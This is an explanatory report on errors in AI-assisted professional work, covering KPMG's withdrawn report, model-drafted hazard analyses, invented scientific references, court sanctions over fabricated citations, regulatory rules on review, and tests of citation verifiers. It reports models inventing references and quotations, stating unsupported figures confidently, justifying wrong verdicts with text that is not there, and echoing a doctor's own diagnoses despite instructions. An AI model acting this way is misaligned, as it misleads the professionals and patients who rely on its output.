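In October 2025, KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and checking citations, examined the report's 45 references. Five were accurate, 28 pointed to a traceable source but had a wrong title, author or date, and 12 were too vague to trace.

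GPTZero's staff also judged whether each of the 33 traceable sources supported the claim it was cited for. The table combines both sets of judgments.

| Reference | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered but traceable (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, though one of the other four may be a misplaced footnote. Eleven of the garbled references led to sources that supported the claims they were cited for. The numbers are small, but a client who checked only whether the references were correct would have learned little about whether the claims were true.

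The report described a Japanese railway's use of AI agents but cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. For a Dutch telecoms company, it cited a page on which "agents" refers to human staff.

UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London confirmed to the Financial Times that KPMG's report misdescribed their use of AI, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. KPMG took the report down in 2026 and said it was investigating. GPTZero suspects the errors came from an AI research tool that overreached in looking for examples of AI agents. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the tool and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

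By then, trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated claims from the report, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. Taking down the report doesn't correct the claims repeated elsewhere. A compliance officer who asked a chatbot how other banks use AI agents could have received one of KPMG's errors with a working link to a respectable news story.

Governments have made the same mistake in their own documents. The Next Web reports that South Africa withdrew its national AI policy after at least six of its 67 academic citations turned out to be fabricated. These cases show that review can fail at large, well-resourced organisations, but not how often it fails, because outsiders chose which reports to check and will have missed others.

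### Hazard analyses and safety cases drafted by models

Engineers were interested in using language models for hazard analysis soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) proposed using a model as a brainstorming partner. An engineer would ask, for example, how a particular part's failure might contribute to a hazard, and then judge the answer.

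Later researchers gave models more of the work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents software for systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). In this method, engineers list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the control actions that could create those hazards, such as braking too late. They then write a safety constraint to prevent each unsafe action. Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested their software on existing analyses by engineers and researchers, and report high accuracy.

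They were evaluating their own tool, and their test material would limit any evaluator, because an existing analysis leaves out whatever its writers missed. A model can reproduce the analysis perfectly and still repeat those omissions, and it may be marked down for finding a real hazard that the engineers overlooked.

Expert judgement can also be inconsistent. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, and a "defeater" is a challenge to one of its claims. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports that two safety experts agreed only weakly on the quality of a set of defeaters written by models. Siddique expects similar disagreement over fault trees. An accuracy score based on one expert's opinion could change considerably with another expert.

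Models can also state numbers confidently where an engineer would expect a calculation or a refusal. In *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025), researchers asked a model for limits on attributes of a planned system, such as its unit cost. It gave figures with no analysis behind them and no warning that they might be wrong. The researchers found the formatting and wording especially misleading because they made the figures look like ordinary engineering requirements.

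The same problem could affect risk ratings. Car industry engineers rate how severe a hazardous event would be, how often drivers are exposed to the situation and how easily they could control it. Those ratings determine how rigorously the company has to develop the part concerned. A model that rates exposure one level too low can therefore weaken the safety requirements even if every sentence in the analysis is true. *SAFARI* (2026) tests several leading models on real industrial analyses of this kind, including the ratings. It describes earlier work as mostly case studies or studies of particular systems. A case study can show that a model produced useful ideas for one machine, but gives little idea of how often models miss hazards on others.

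### Why a missing hazard is hard to notice

A false hazard takes time to check, but the engineer can see it in the draft. For example, if the draft lists a risk that a pump could overheat a tank it isn't connected to, the engineer can check the design and delete the entry. A missing hazard leaves no entry to check, so to find it the engineer has to think through the system again without the draft, which is the work the draft was supposed to save.

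This also makes the number of missing hazards difficult to estimate. If a draft has 40 entries and the engineer deletes four, the remaining 36 may all be correct, but nobody knows whether the machine has 36 hazards or 60. Two people working separately can get a rough idea from how much their lists overlap. If one finds 30 hazards, the other finds 28 and they share 24, a standard estimate of the total is 30 × 28 / 24 = 35. Together they have found 34, so perhaps one is missing. (The true number is probably higher, because both will tend to find the obvious hazards.)

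Now suppose the second engineer starts from the first list and confirms 28 of its 30 entries without adding any. The same formula gives 30 × 28 / 28 = 30, which suggests that nothing is missing. The review looks reassuring because the second engineer didn't work independently, and neither does an engineer who starts from a model's draft.

An omission can therefore express certainty. A hazard analysis implies that the hazards it lists are the ones that matter, and a reader cannot see the model's uncertainty about a hazard it left out.

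Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models 60 scenarios with sensor readings. The models almost always noticed when a single reading exceeded its limit, a hazard that a rule already covers. When several readings were high at once but each was still below its limit, they consistently gave no precautionary warning. An operator would have taken the silence as an all-clear. The models were older, including GPT-4o, and one researcher designed the scenarios, so the result may not apply to current systems.

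Doctors can check an AI scribe's note against their memory of the consultation, and against a recording if there is one. They can still miss omissions. The scribe can't write down a tremor that the doctor noticed but never mentioned, and the doctor may be too busy reading the rest of the note to notice that the tremor is missing. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, AI notes contained an average of about 37 separate claims, compared with 19 in the clinicians' own notes. Engineers analyzing the hazards of a new machine have no recording to check their analysis against, and may only discover a gap after an accident.

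### Invented references in the scientific literature

Clinicians, policy analysts and engineers rely on published research, so invented references in that research can affect their work even if they never use AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large databases, used a model to remove non-academic items and repair badly extracted titles, and then looked up the rest on Google Scholar.

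Some real references fail this kind of search because of typing errors or obscure journals. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the failure rate before language models were common and counted only later failures above that rate. This method can estimate how many references are invented but cannot identify which ones. The table gives their estimates for August 2025.

| Collection | Share of references invented | Number that month |
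|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (medical and biological journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues put the total for 2025 at 146,932. Almost two thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, for which they examined a 10% sample of papers. The PubMed Central rate is about one reference in 370, far higher than the rate of one in 24,000 found by the *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers. The two rates measure different things, because the *Lancet* audit covers a longer period and counts fakes the auditors identified, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate a statistical excess near the peak.

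Most of the increase came from papers in which fewer than a tenth of the references were untraceable, so a few careless authors can't explain it. This makes the problem harder to spot, because a reader who checks three references in such a paper will probably find that all three are real.

Peer review caught few untraceable references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints containing such references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the suspect references remained. Models with search tools still invent references, as *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports.

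Once a journal prints an invented reference, other authors can copy it. Google Scholar may then list the title as a cited work, so someone who looks it up will find an entry. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries. Their method accepts a title if several papers have cited it, so their count could miss the invented references that are copied most often.

Their total also leaves out real papers that don't support the claims attached to them, which they consider the more common problem. They expect errors to be more frequent in clinical records, government reports and company documents, because science has better indexes and more layers of review. They measured only scientific papers, but the expectation is plausible. Hospitals have no index where they can look up a sentence from a consultation, and engineers can't look up a hazard that nobody has written down.

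## Who must answer for AI-assisted work

When review misses an invented case or a record of an examination that never took place, courts and regulators usually look first at the person who signed. Most of the rules that make signers responsible are older than language models, and each rests on an assumption about what a signer can check. A lawyer can open a case and read it, and a clinician can sometimes retrace the reasons for a recommendation, but a chief executive can't personally check every line of an annual report.

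### What a lawyer's signature promises

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, anyone who signs a paper in a US federal civil case certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, or in a serious argument for changing it. The signer must first make a reasonable inquiry, so an honest belief in the arguments isn't enough if a reasonable person would have checked them.

In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the US Supreme Court applied this objective standard to clients who sign as well as to their lawyers. A directory publisher had accused a competitor of copying false entries that the publisher had planted in its own directory. A judge's law clerk spent an hour on the telephone and found that nine of the ten supposedly false entries were correct.

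Rule 11 doesn't fit false citations neatly, because it covers legal arguments and doesn't mention the citations that support them. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the suit over military health benefits in which a government lawyer filed false quotations, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina found that the lawyer's arguments were legally valid even though the quotations and holdings behind them were not. He therefore relied on the court's inherent authority, a general power to punish abuse of the judicial process. Some other courts have used Rule 11 in similar cases.

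The lawyer said he had meant to check the AI's text but had accidentally failed to. The judge replied that fabricated legal authority is now a foreseeable result of using these tools for legal analysis, so a lawyer who hands research and writing to them "assumes the risk".

*Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey and Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (Sharp, 2025) is an English High Court judgment on two cases. In one, a barrister who had cited five cases that didn't exist argued that the legal principles were sound and that other authorities supported them. Her side compared this to a mislabelled tin with the right product inside. The court said the comparison "entirely misses the point".

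The judgment requires lawyers to check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using it to advise a client or argue in court. The duty also applies when someone else did the research. In the second case, a solicitor had filed research done by his client, who was claiming £89.4 million. Of the 45 citations before the court, 18 were to cases that didn't exist, and one invented decision carried the name of the judge reading the papers.

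Sharp also considered a tribunal's suggestion that people should ask an AI tool not to answer when it isn't sure. The court did not think this materially reduced the risk, so an English lawyer still has to look the case up, however confident the model's answer sounds.

American guidance leaves more room for judgement. Under the American Bar Association's advisory Formal Opinion 512 (2024), how much a lawyer should check AI output depends on the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to reread every contract if they have already tested the tool on a sample and found the summaries accurate.

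In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit told lawyers to examine every citation they present, whatever tool they used, so checking a sample is not enough. The lawyer in that case had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, then spent six hours working on the draft, evidently without reading the cases it cited. Every authority was real, but three quotations were invented, and the brief described one decision as reversing a sentencing increase that it had upheld.

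The court in *Farris* held that leaving the review to staff did not satisfy the lawyer's duty. It removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and sent its opinion to disciplinary officials. His client, who had a court-appointed lawyer because he couldn't afford to hire one, had to wait for someone else to write new briefs. The law firm Kegler Brown compares *Farris* with a Seventh Circuit decision from the same week and finds that the courts agree on the duty to verify but differ on how harshly to punish a breach.

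### Disclosing, certifying and answering for errors

Rules on AI in court filings impose three kinds of duty, often in combination.

| Duty | What the signer does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Tells the court that AI helped write the document | Nobody checked the text |
| Certify | States that the authorities are sound | The statement is false |
| Answer for errors | Faces sanctions if they aren't sound | Nobody notices the error |

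Several of Florida's local circuits had set their own requirements for filers to disclose AI use and certify that their documents were accurate. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) replaced these with a statewide rule. Under the rule, which took effect on 15 June 2026, everyone who signs a filing in the state's courts represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". A companion order forbids local courts to impose their own AI disclosure or certification requirements.

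Signers vouch for the grounds of their document only to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, but the new promise about authorities has no such qualification. A lawyer who cites an invented case has therefore made a false representation, even if they sincerely believed the case was real. The judge must still hear the lawyer before imposing a sanction, and can choose a mild one. The rule is less clear about real cases that don't support the point they are cited for. The court didn't define "accurately cited", which could require describing the holding correctly, or only getting the name, number and quotation right.

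Florida was probably right to drop routine disclosure. A judge who knows that AI helped with a document still doesn't know which sentences to doubt, and once most filings carry a notice, the judge can't use it to decide which filings to doubt either. Some lawyers also can't give an accurate notice, whereas Florida's promise applies however the signer found the case. The barrister in *Ayinde*, for example, denied using AI for research but later said she might have read AI-generated summaries in search results without realising what they were.

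Openness matters much more after an error comes to light. The judge in *Fivehouse* faulted the government lawyer for not mentioning AI in either his written explanation or his opening statement. English courts consider whether a lawyer gives an immediate, full and truthful explanation. Clients may also want disclosure for reasons such as confidentiality and fees, and the Sixth Circuit suggests that lawyers consider whether to tell them.

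Certification makes signers think about the citations when they file, although people who sign without reading will sign the certification too. It may be most useful for people without lawyers, who account for most of the American cases in Charlotin's database. Codes of professional conduct don't bind them, but Rule 11 and the Florida rule do. They can usually check whether a case exists, but working out what it holds is harder without legal training. A rule that is fair to a lawyer may therefore be too demanding for a tenant fighting an eviction.

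English judges can respond to a lawyer's errors with public criticism, an order for costs, referral to a regulator or contempt proceedings, which can lead to two years in prison. For contempt, the lawyer must have known that the material was false or lacked an honest belief that it was true, so carelessness is not enough. Sharp reserves referral to the police for the worst cases of deliberate deception, but says that public criticism alone will rarely be enough.

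### Can a clinician see the basis for the advice?

In American medicine, how the law treats software depends partly on whether someone can check its output. The FDA regulates medical devices, but Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the agency sorts such software into "device" and "non-device" products and regulates only the first kind as devices.

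A product must meet four conditions to count as non-device software. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, quotes the fourth, which says that the software's purpose must include letting a professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't have to rely primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient. The FDA interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

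According to an article in the National Law Review, a reviewable product should explain in plain language its data sources, its methods, how its maker validated it, its limits and the relevant facts about the patient. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA believes software for time-critical decisions may not allow independent review, but that the agency hasn't explained which decisions are time-critical. The FDA will also ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

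This test suits software that applies a published rule. If a program recommends a lower dose because a patient's kidney function is below a stated threshold, the doctor can check the test result against the rule and reach the same conclusion. A language model can write an equally clear explanation, but that explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at the dose. The doctor can still open the cited guideline and see whether it supports the dose for this patient, which is the check that matters for a single prescription. It is less clear whether this check counts as reviewing "the basis" of the recommendation, and Covington points out that the guidance does not address AI.

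The condition also depends on the software's intended use, which may differ from how doctors actually use it. A product that displays every source could qualify as reviewable even if busy doctors never open one. In the Chinese hospital trial, specialists spent only seconds on each chatbot report. The exemption shifts much of the safety work from the regulator to clinicians, which is fair only if they have time to do it.

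The rules may change. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, describes the paper's central idea as two scales, one for how independently a device acts and one for how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool that explains a condition to a patient would generally rank lower on these scales than one that can start clinical orders. Regulating devices this way would at least tie the level of regulation to the stakes, which the reviewability test does only indirectly.

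### Banks, brokers and high-risk systems

Financial rules mostly allow for the fact that no one person can check everything. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the two executives who certify a listed company's annual report state that they have reviewed it and that, as far as they know, it contains no materially false statement. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls. An executive could therefore honestly certify a claim without knowing that the word "probably" had been removed from it three drafts earlier, and investigators would ask whether the company's controls should have caught the change.

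Banks take a similar approach to models, based on 2011 guidance from US banking regulators. A bank keeps a list of its models, tests them before use and has people who didn't build them challenge their assumptions. The guidance also covered models bought from vendors. But the regulators had in mind models that turn data into numerical estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A bank can test those estimates by waiting to see who defaults. No later event like that exposes a bad summary of a regulation, so somebody has to check the summary against the regulation.

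Record-keeping rules help to establish what went wrong, up to a point. American brokers must keep copies of their business communications, generally for three years. A copy of a letter to a client proves what the broker sent, but it doesn't show whether anyone opened the source behind a claim. To show that, a firm would also need to keep the model's draft, the passages it retrieved and the reviewer's changes.

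Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the subject of the invented compliance answer, addresses over-reliance on AI, which it calls automation bias. It also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system. The Act requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it, and the organisation using it to appoint people with the competence, training and authority to do so. That organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may make the invented six-year rule sound more believable.

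The Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties in credit scoring and similar uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest, so a bank that planned around the original date needs to confirm which one applies.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems. A bank's credit-scoring tool is high-risk, but a chatbot that a compliance officer asks about the law generally isn't. The Act treats AI that helps judges research the law as high-risk, but not AI that gives lawyers the same help. An AI component that keeps a machine safe can also count as high-risk. A model that an engineer uses to draft the machine's fault tree isn't part of the machine, so Article 14 probably doesn't cover it, and accountability has to rest on the engineer's signature.

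### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they had little real control. This protects the technology and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, much of the blame fell on the operators or pilots, although confusing instruments or automation had contributed.

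The argument is strong for a doctor whose hospital chose the AI scribe, set the length of appointments and expects a signed note before the next patient comes in. The doctor is allowed to correct anything in the draft, but needs time to compare it with the consultation and has to notice what is missing. Since flawed advice misled even doctors with AI training, a warning to stay alert doesn't give the doctor much more control.

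It is much weaker for the government lawyer in *Fivehouse*. He decided to use AI after accidentally saving another document over his brief, and he could have looked up every quotation before filing. His office later told its staff to verify each quotation "with your eyes" in the actual case.

*Ayinde* falls between the two. The barrister was still in training when she first had to defend her citations in court. She said that nobody had checked her written work, which her chambers disputed. The charity that instructed her was overstretched and had no practice of checking barristers' citations. The High Court cleared the charity's paralegal completely. It found grounds for contempt proceedings against the barrister but didn't start them, partly because in proceedings against her alone it couldn't examine the role of the people who had trained her, supervised her and given her work. It asked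 her regulator to look into her supervision, but noted that she could have checked her cases on the National Archives' website or in a law library.

The usual reply to Elish's argument is that whoever signs a document has always been responsible for checking it. Partners signed briefs by junior lawyers long before ChatGPT, and a partner who filed a junior's invented case couldn't escape responsibility by blaming the junior. The judge in *Fivehouse* added that a more lenient rule would leave courts with no effective way to police careless use of AI. This reply is a good one where the signer could have found the error with reasonable effort, but it doesn't show that only the signer should be held responsible.

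Courts already hold employers responsible in some cases. Rule 11 normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, though a judge who relies on inherent authority, as in *Fivehouse*, doesn't have to follow that part of the rule. In *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, an Alabama case that UIC Law Library describes, a federal judge suspended a lawyer from practising in the district for three months. The judge also disqualified his firm from the case, reprimanded it publicly and ordered the lawyer and the firm to pay more than $47,000 in legal fees. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, local lawyers working with an out-of-state lawyer had to pay more than $14,000 because they had failed to "meaningfully participate". In the Delaware case about *Perconti*, the judge fined the lawyer but did not penalize his firm.

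Sharp goes further than fining firms after the event. She calls on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to make sure their lawyers understand and follow the rules, and tells them to expect questions about those measures at future hearings. Such questions will achieve little if a firm can answer them with a policy document and a training course. The High Court concluded that issuing guidance wasn't enough. Courts would learn more by asking how many hours the firm allowed for reading the cases in the brief.

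Software suppliers have so far paid much less. Judges in these cases deal with the lawyers and parties in front of them, so a lawyer who blames the software would normally have to bring a separate claim against its maker, and the contract may well limit the maker's liability. In medicine, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that American healthcare provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

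Suppliers would benefit from that rule, but they have a point. A supplier doesn't know that a patient has already refused a drug, and it can't make a doctor read the draft. If suppliers had to pay for every error a signer missed, they might make their tools decline more questions or charge more. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and model developers, warns that badly calibrated regulation could delay useful tools. It also wants the rules to centre on clinician oversight, which would leave part of the burden with clinicians. However, a supplier can compare errors across thousands of customers and correct a fault once for all of them, while a small clinic sees only its own patients. The supplier also decides whether the product shows the passage behind a claim.

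It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for the errors it can prevent. Suppliers should answer for their published error rates and for advertising such as "hallucination-free", because customers can't easily test either. Employers should answer for workloads that make checking impossible. A lawyer who files an invented case would still have little excuse, since checking that a case exists takes minutes.

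Hazard analysis is harder to fit into this scheme. If an employer wants the engineer's signature to cover hazards missing from a model's draft, it has to pay someone to analyse the machine without seeing that draft.

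## Which checks catch errors, and what they cost

Before signing a document, a reader can check whether each source exists, whether it contains any words quoted from it, whether it supports the claim, and whether the conclusion follows. Software is good at detecting citations to sources that don't exist, but much less useful for judging whether a conclusion follows.

### Does the source exist, and does the quotation appear in it?

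Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested how well AI can check court citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before chatbots were common, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 AI-written descriptions of court rulings. AI agents then looked for the errors using web search and CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. The table shows the share of each type of error that two of the agents caught.

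| Error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist | 100% | 100% |
| Citation belongs to a different case | 100% | 100% |
| Misquotation | 95% | 79% |
| Ruling misdescribed | 83% | 60% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 19% |

The Gemini and GPT-5 agents both caught every invented case but also raised many false alarms. Of the 132 genuine citations in the test excerpts that CourtListener couldn't find, Gemini flagged 66% and GPT-5 flagged 25%. About 60% of GPT-5's flags overall were wrong, compared with about 25% for Claude Code, a commercial agent running Opus 4.8. But Claude Code caught only 63% of the errors, while GPT-5 caught 84%. Real briefs usually contain fewer errors than these excerpts did, so a larger share of the flags would be false.

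The checking also takes a lot of computing. GPT-5 averaged 15 steps per excerpt, and the typical excerpt had two citations. It reached its 30-step limit on nearly 30% of excerpts, sometimes because it repeated a search that had already failed. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected cites more than 1,000 authorities. A lawyer with a complete commercial database can skip the agent and look up each citation directly.

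Checking quotations doesn't require a language model either, if the checker has the full text. The planted misquotations changed only a word or two, which a tired reader could easily miss but an ordinary text search would find. The search will raise some false alarms over brackets, poor scans and spelling variants such as "fact checking" and "factchecking". It also checks only words in quotation marks, so it would have missed the false statements left in the corrected brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*.

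### Does the source support the claim?

In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), Verma, a researcher at Bloomberg, tested this step separately by taking citations from American court opinions and briefs and either replacing the cited case or changing only the page number. Fourteen model set-ups then judged whether the cited text supported the claim. They caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

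In one example, the correct page said that courts must analyse statements in context. The substituted page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and gave as its reason a sentence about context that wasn't on the page.

Princeton CITP attributes its agent's trouble with page numbers to free databases, which often leave out the official ones. Missing page numbers can't be the whole explanation, because Verma gave the models the text of the cited page and they still missed many errors. Verma found that they tended to accept a page on the right topic without checking whether it made the specific point it was cited for.

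Roughly two thirds of the errors that GPT-5 missed came with an explanation that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" stated something it didn't. A verifier's explanation can therefore be as confident and wrong as the draft it checks, so a lawyer should read the page itself. When a missed error involved a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. A text search would have caught most of those errors, so it makes sense to run one before using a model.

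Stricter instructions helped the models catch more wrong pages, but also made them flag more good citations. Verma told the models to look for quoted words and to reject pages that were merely on the same topic. On briefs, Claude Opus 4.6 went from catching 54% of wrong pages to 77%, while the share of good citations it wrongly flagged rose from 5% to 7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from catching 75% to 91%, but its false alarms rose from 12% to 37%.

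A wrong page number is often less serious than a wrong statement of law, because the case may support the claim on another page. Some altered citations may also have been sound by chance. Legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. Models released since the test may do better, though the newer and larger models in it didn't consistently do better than the others.

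### Does the conclusion follow?

A brief can describe real cases accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes translating legal claims into a formal language so that software can check arguments the way it checks mathematical proofs. A model could then propose any argument, but only those that passed the check would reach the reader. This would be valuable for rules with precise conditions, such as a filing deadline. But somebody has to confirm that the translation is faithful, and lawyers often disagree about what a rule means. When they do, a valid proof only establishes what follows from one reading.

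Goo and colleagues built their verifier to check whether a passage supports a sentence, which is a different task from determining whether an answer is correct. When they tried it on medical questions where the right answer was a study's yes-or-no conclusion, its verdicts agreed with those answers barely more often than chance.

A conclusion can also fail because of something the draft leaves out. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, gives the example of a draft that omits an authority the court must follow. A reviewer can find this kind of omission, like a missing hazard, only by repeating the work. A clinician who confirms every reference in a treatment plan can likewise miss a drug interaction that the plan doesn't mention.

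### What a strict verifier costs

Goo and colleagues tested two verifiers on scientific claims. AttrScore accepted 90% of supported claims and caught 54% of unsupported ones. GPT-4o was stricter, accepting only 46% of supported claims but catching 92% of unsupported ones. At these rates, if 10 of a report's 100 citations were unsupported, AttrScore would catch about 5 of them and wrongly flag 9 supported citations, while GPT-4o would catch about 9 and wrongly flag about 49.

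| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported citations flagged (of 10) | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| Supported citations flagged (of 90) | 9.0 | 48.6 |
| Total flagged | 14.4 | 57.8 |
| Unsupported citations missed | 4.6 | 0.8 |

If each flagged citation takes six minutes to check, the lenient verifier's flags take about an hour and a half and the strict verifier's nearly six hours. Checking all 100 citations would take ten hours. The strict verifier finds about four more errors for 43 more checks, or roughly one per 11 extra checks. Those checks are well worth the time if the report sets drug doses, but probably not if it is background reading for a meeting.

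The labelled claims were unusually hard to judge, so the hours are only illustrative. The two verifiers differ little in skill. When Goo and colleagues adjusted them to catch the same share of bad citations, both required about the same amount of human review. An organisation can therefore use a cheap verifier and choose how strict to make it.

### A rule for setting the threshold

Goo and colleagues use a method called split conformal prediction to choose the threshold. The verifier gives each citation a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that the source is more likely to support the claim. The user decides what share of unsupported citations, *a*, they are willing to miss, and then does the following:

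1. Collect *n* citations that people have judged unsupported.
2. Score them with the verifier and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Find the score at position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Flag every new citation with that score or a lower one.

With 99 known unsupported citations and *a* = 0.10, *k* is 100 × 0.90 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th score in the list. If a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the 90th old score, so the rule flags it. The rule therefore has at least a 90% chance of catching it, however accurate the verifier is, though a poor verifier also flags more good citations.

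The "+ 1" counts the new citation and matters most when there are few examples. With 25 examples and a target of 90%, a threshold set without it caught 85% of unsupported citations, while one set with it caught 92%. Higher targets need more examples. To guarantee 99%, a user needs at least 99, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

The 90% guarantee is an average over many possible sets of examples, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that catches less than 90%. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, and it doesn't mean that 90% of the unflagged citations are sound. If 10 of a report's 100 citations are unsupported, the rule misses one on average, and if 50 are, it misses five. The guarantee also doesn't cover claims with no citation.

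The weakest point is the assumption that new errors resemble those used to set the threshold. Goo and colleagues set thresholds using passages from the right paper that didn't answer the question. These were easy to reject, with an average score of 0.20. They then tested the thresholds on scientific claims that people had judged unsupported by a passage on the same topic. These claims scored 0.50 on average. The threshold meant to catch 90% of errors caught 37% of them, and the one meant to catch 98% caught only 61%.

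Resetting the threshold with examples from the new field restores the guarantee but means reviewing more citations. A hospital therefore can't use a law firm's threshold, and a firm that changes its research tool should check its own again. Collecting the examples also takes a lot of work, because if one citation in 20 is unsupported, somebody has to read about 2,000 to find 99 unsupported ones. A firm could create unsupported citations by altering page numbers, as Verma did, but the guarantee would then cover only errors of that kind.

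Goo and colleagues say the system must not be the only safeguard in safety-critical work, where experts still need to review the flagged sentences.

### Who should answer first, the doctor or the AI?

A diagnosis often has no citation to look up, but a clinician can compare it with a second opinion. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI gives an opinion first. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, while the other 43 answered first and then consulted the AI. The software could then summarise where doctor and AI agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis.

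Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference works. The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance, because the researchers designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group led by 8.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

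The 75% comes from the second group's own answers before they consulted the AI, so some of that group's improvement may reflect a second look at the case. Because both groups could see the summary of disagreements, the trial can't isolate its effect. An earlier trial with the same cases found no clear benefit from ordinary GPT-4. Everett and colleagues credit their design for the difference, and they may be right, but their doctors also had more experience with AI than those in the earlier trial.

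When doctors asked the AI second, they pasted in their own answers along with the case, and these unexpectedly sometimes influenced the AI's answers even though it was instructed to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second, but only 3% when it went first. A doctor may mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

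It might be better to have the AI analyse the case without seeing the doctor's answer, and to hide its opinion until the doctor has finished. The software would then compare two independent opinions. This would take the doctor little extra time, but the trial didn't test it.

Consulting the AI second improved the decisions in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so the trial provides little evidence about which order protects patients better when the AI is wrong. The case for the engineer going first is stronger in hazard analysis, because only a list made without seeing the draft can help estimate what the draft left out.

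### A record for each claim

Checks are easier to trust if the next reader can see what the checker looked at. A claim record is a short entry listing the claim, its source, the relevant passage, who checked it and when, and any remaining doubt. The table shows what the bank's compliance officer might have written about the invented answer on the EU AI Act.

| | Awareness of over-reliance | Two staff confirm each output | Six-year record of overrides |
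|---|---|---|---|
| **Source** | Article 14(4)(b) | Article 14(4)(a) | Article 14(9) |
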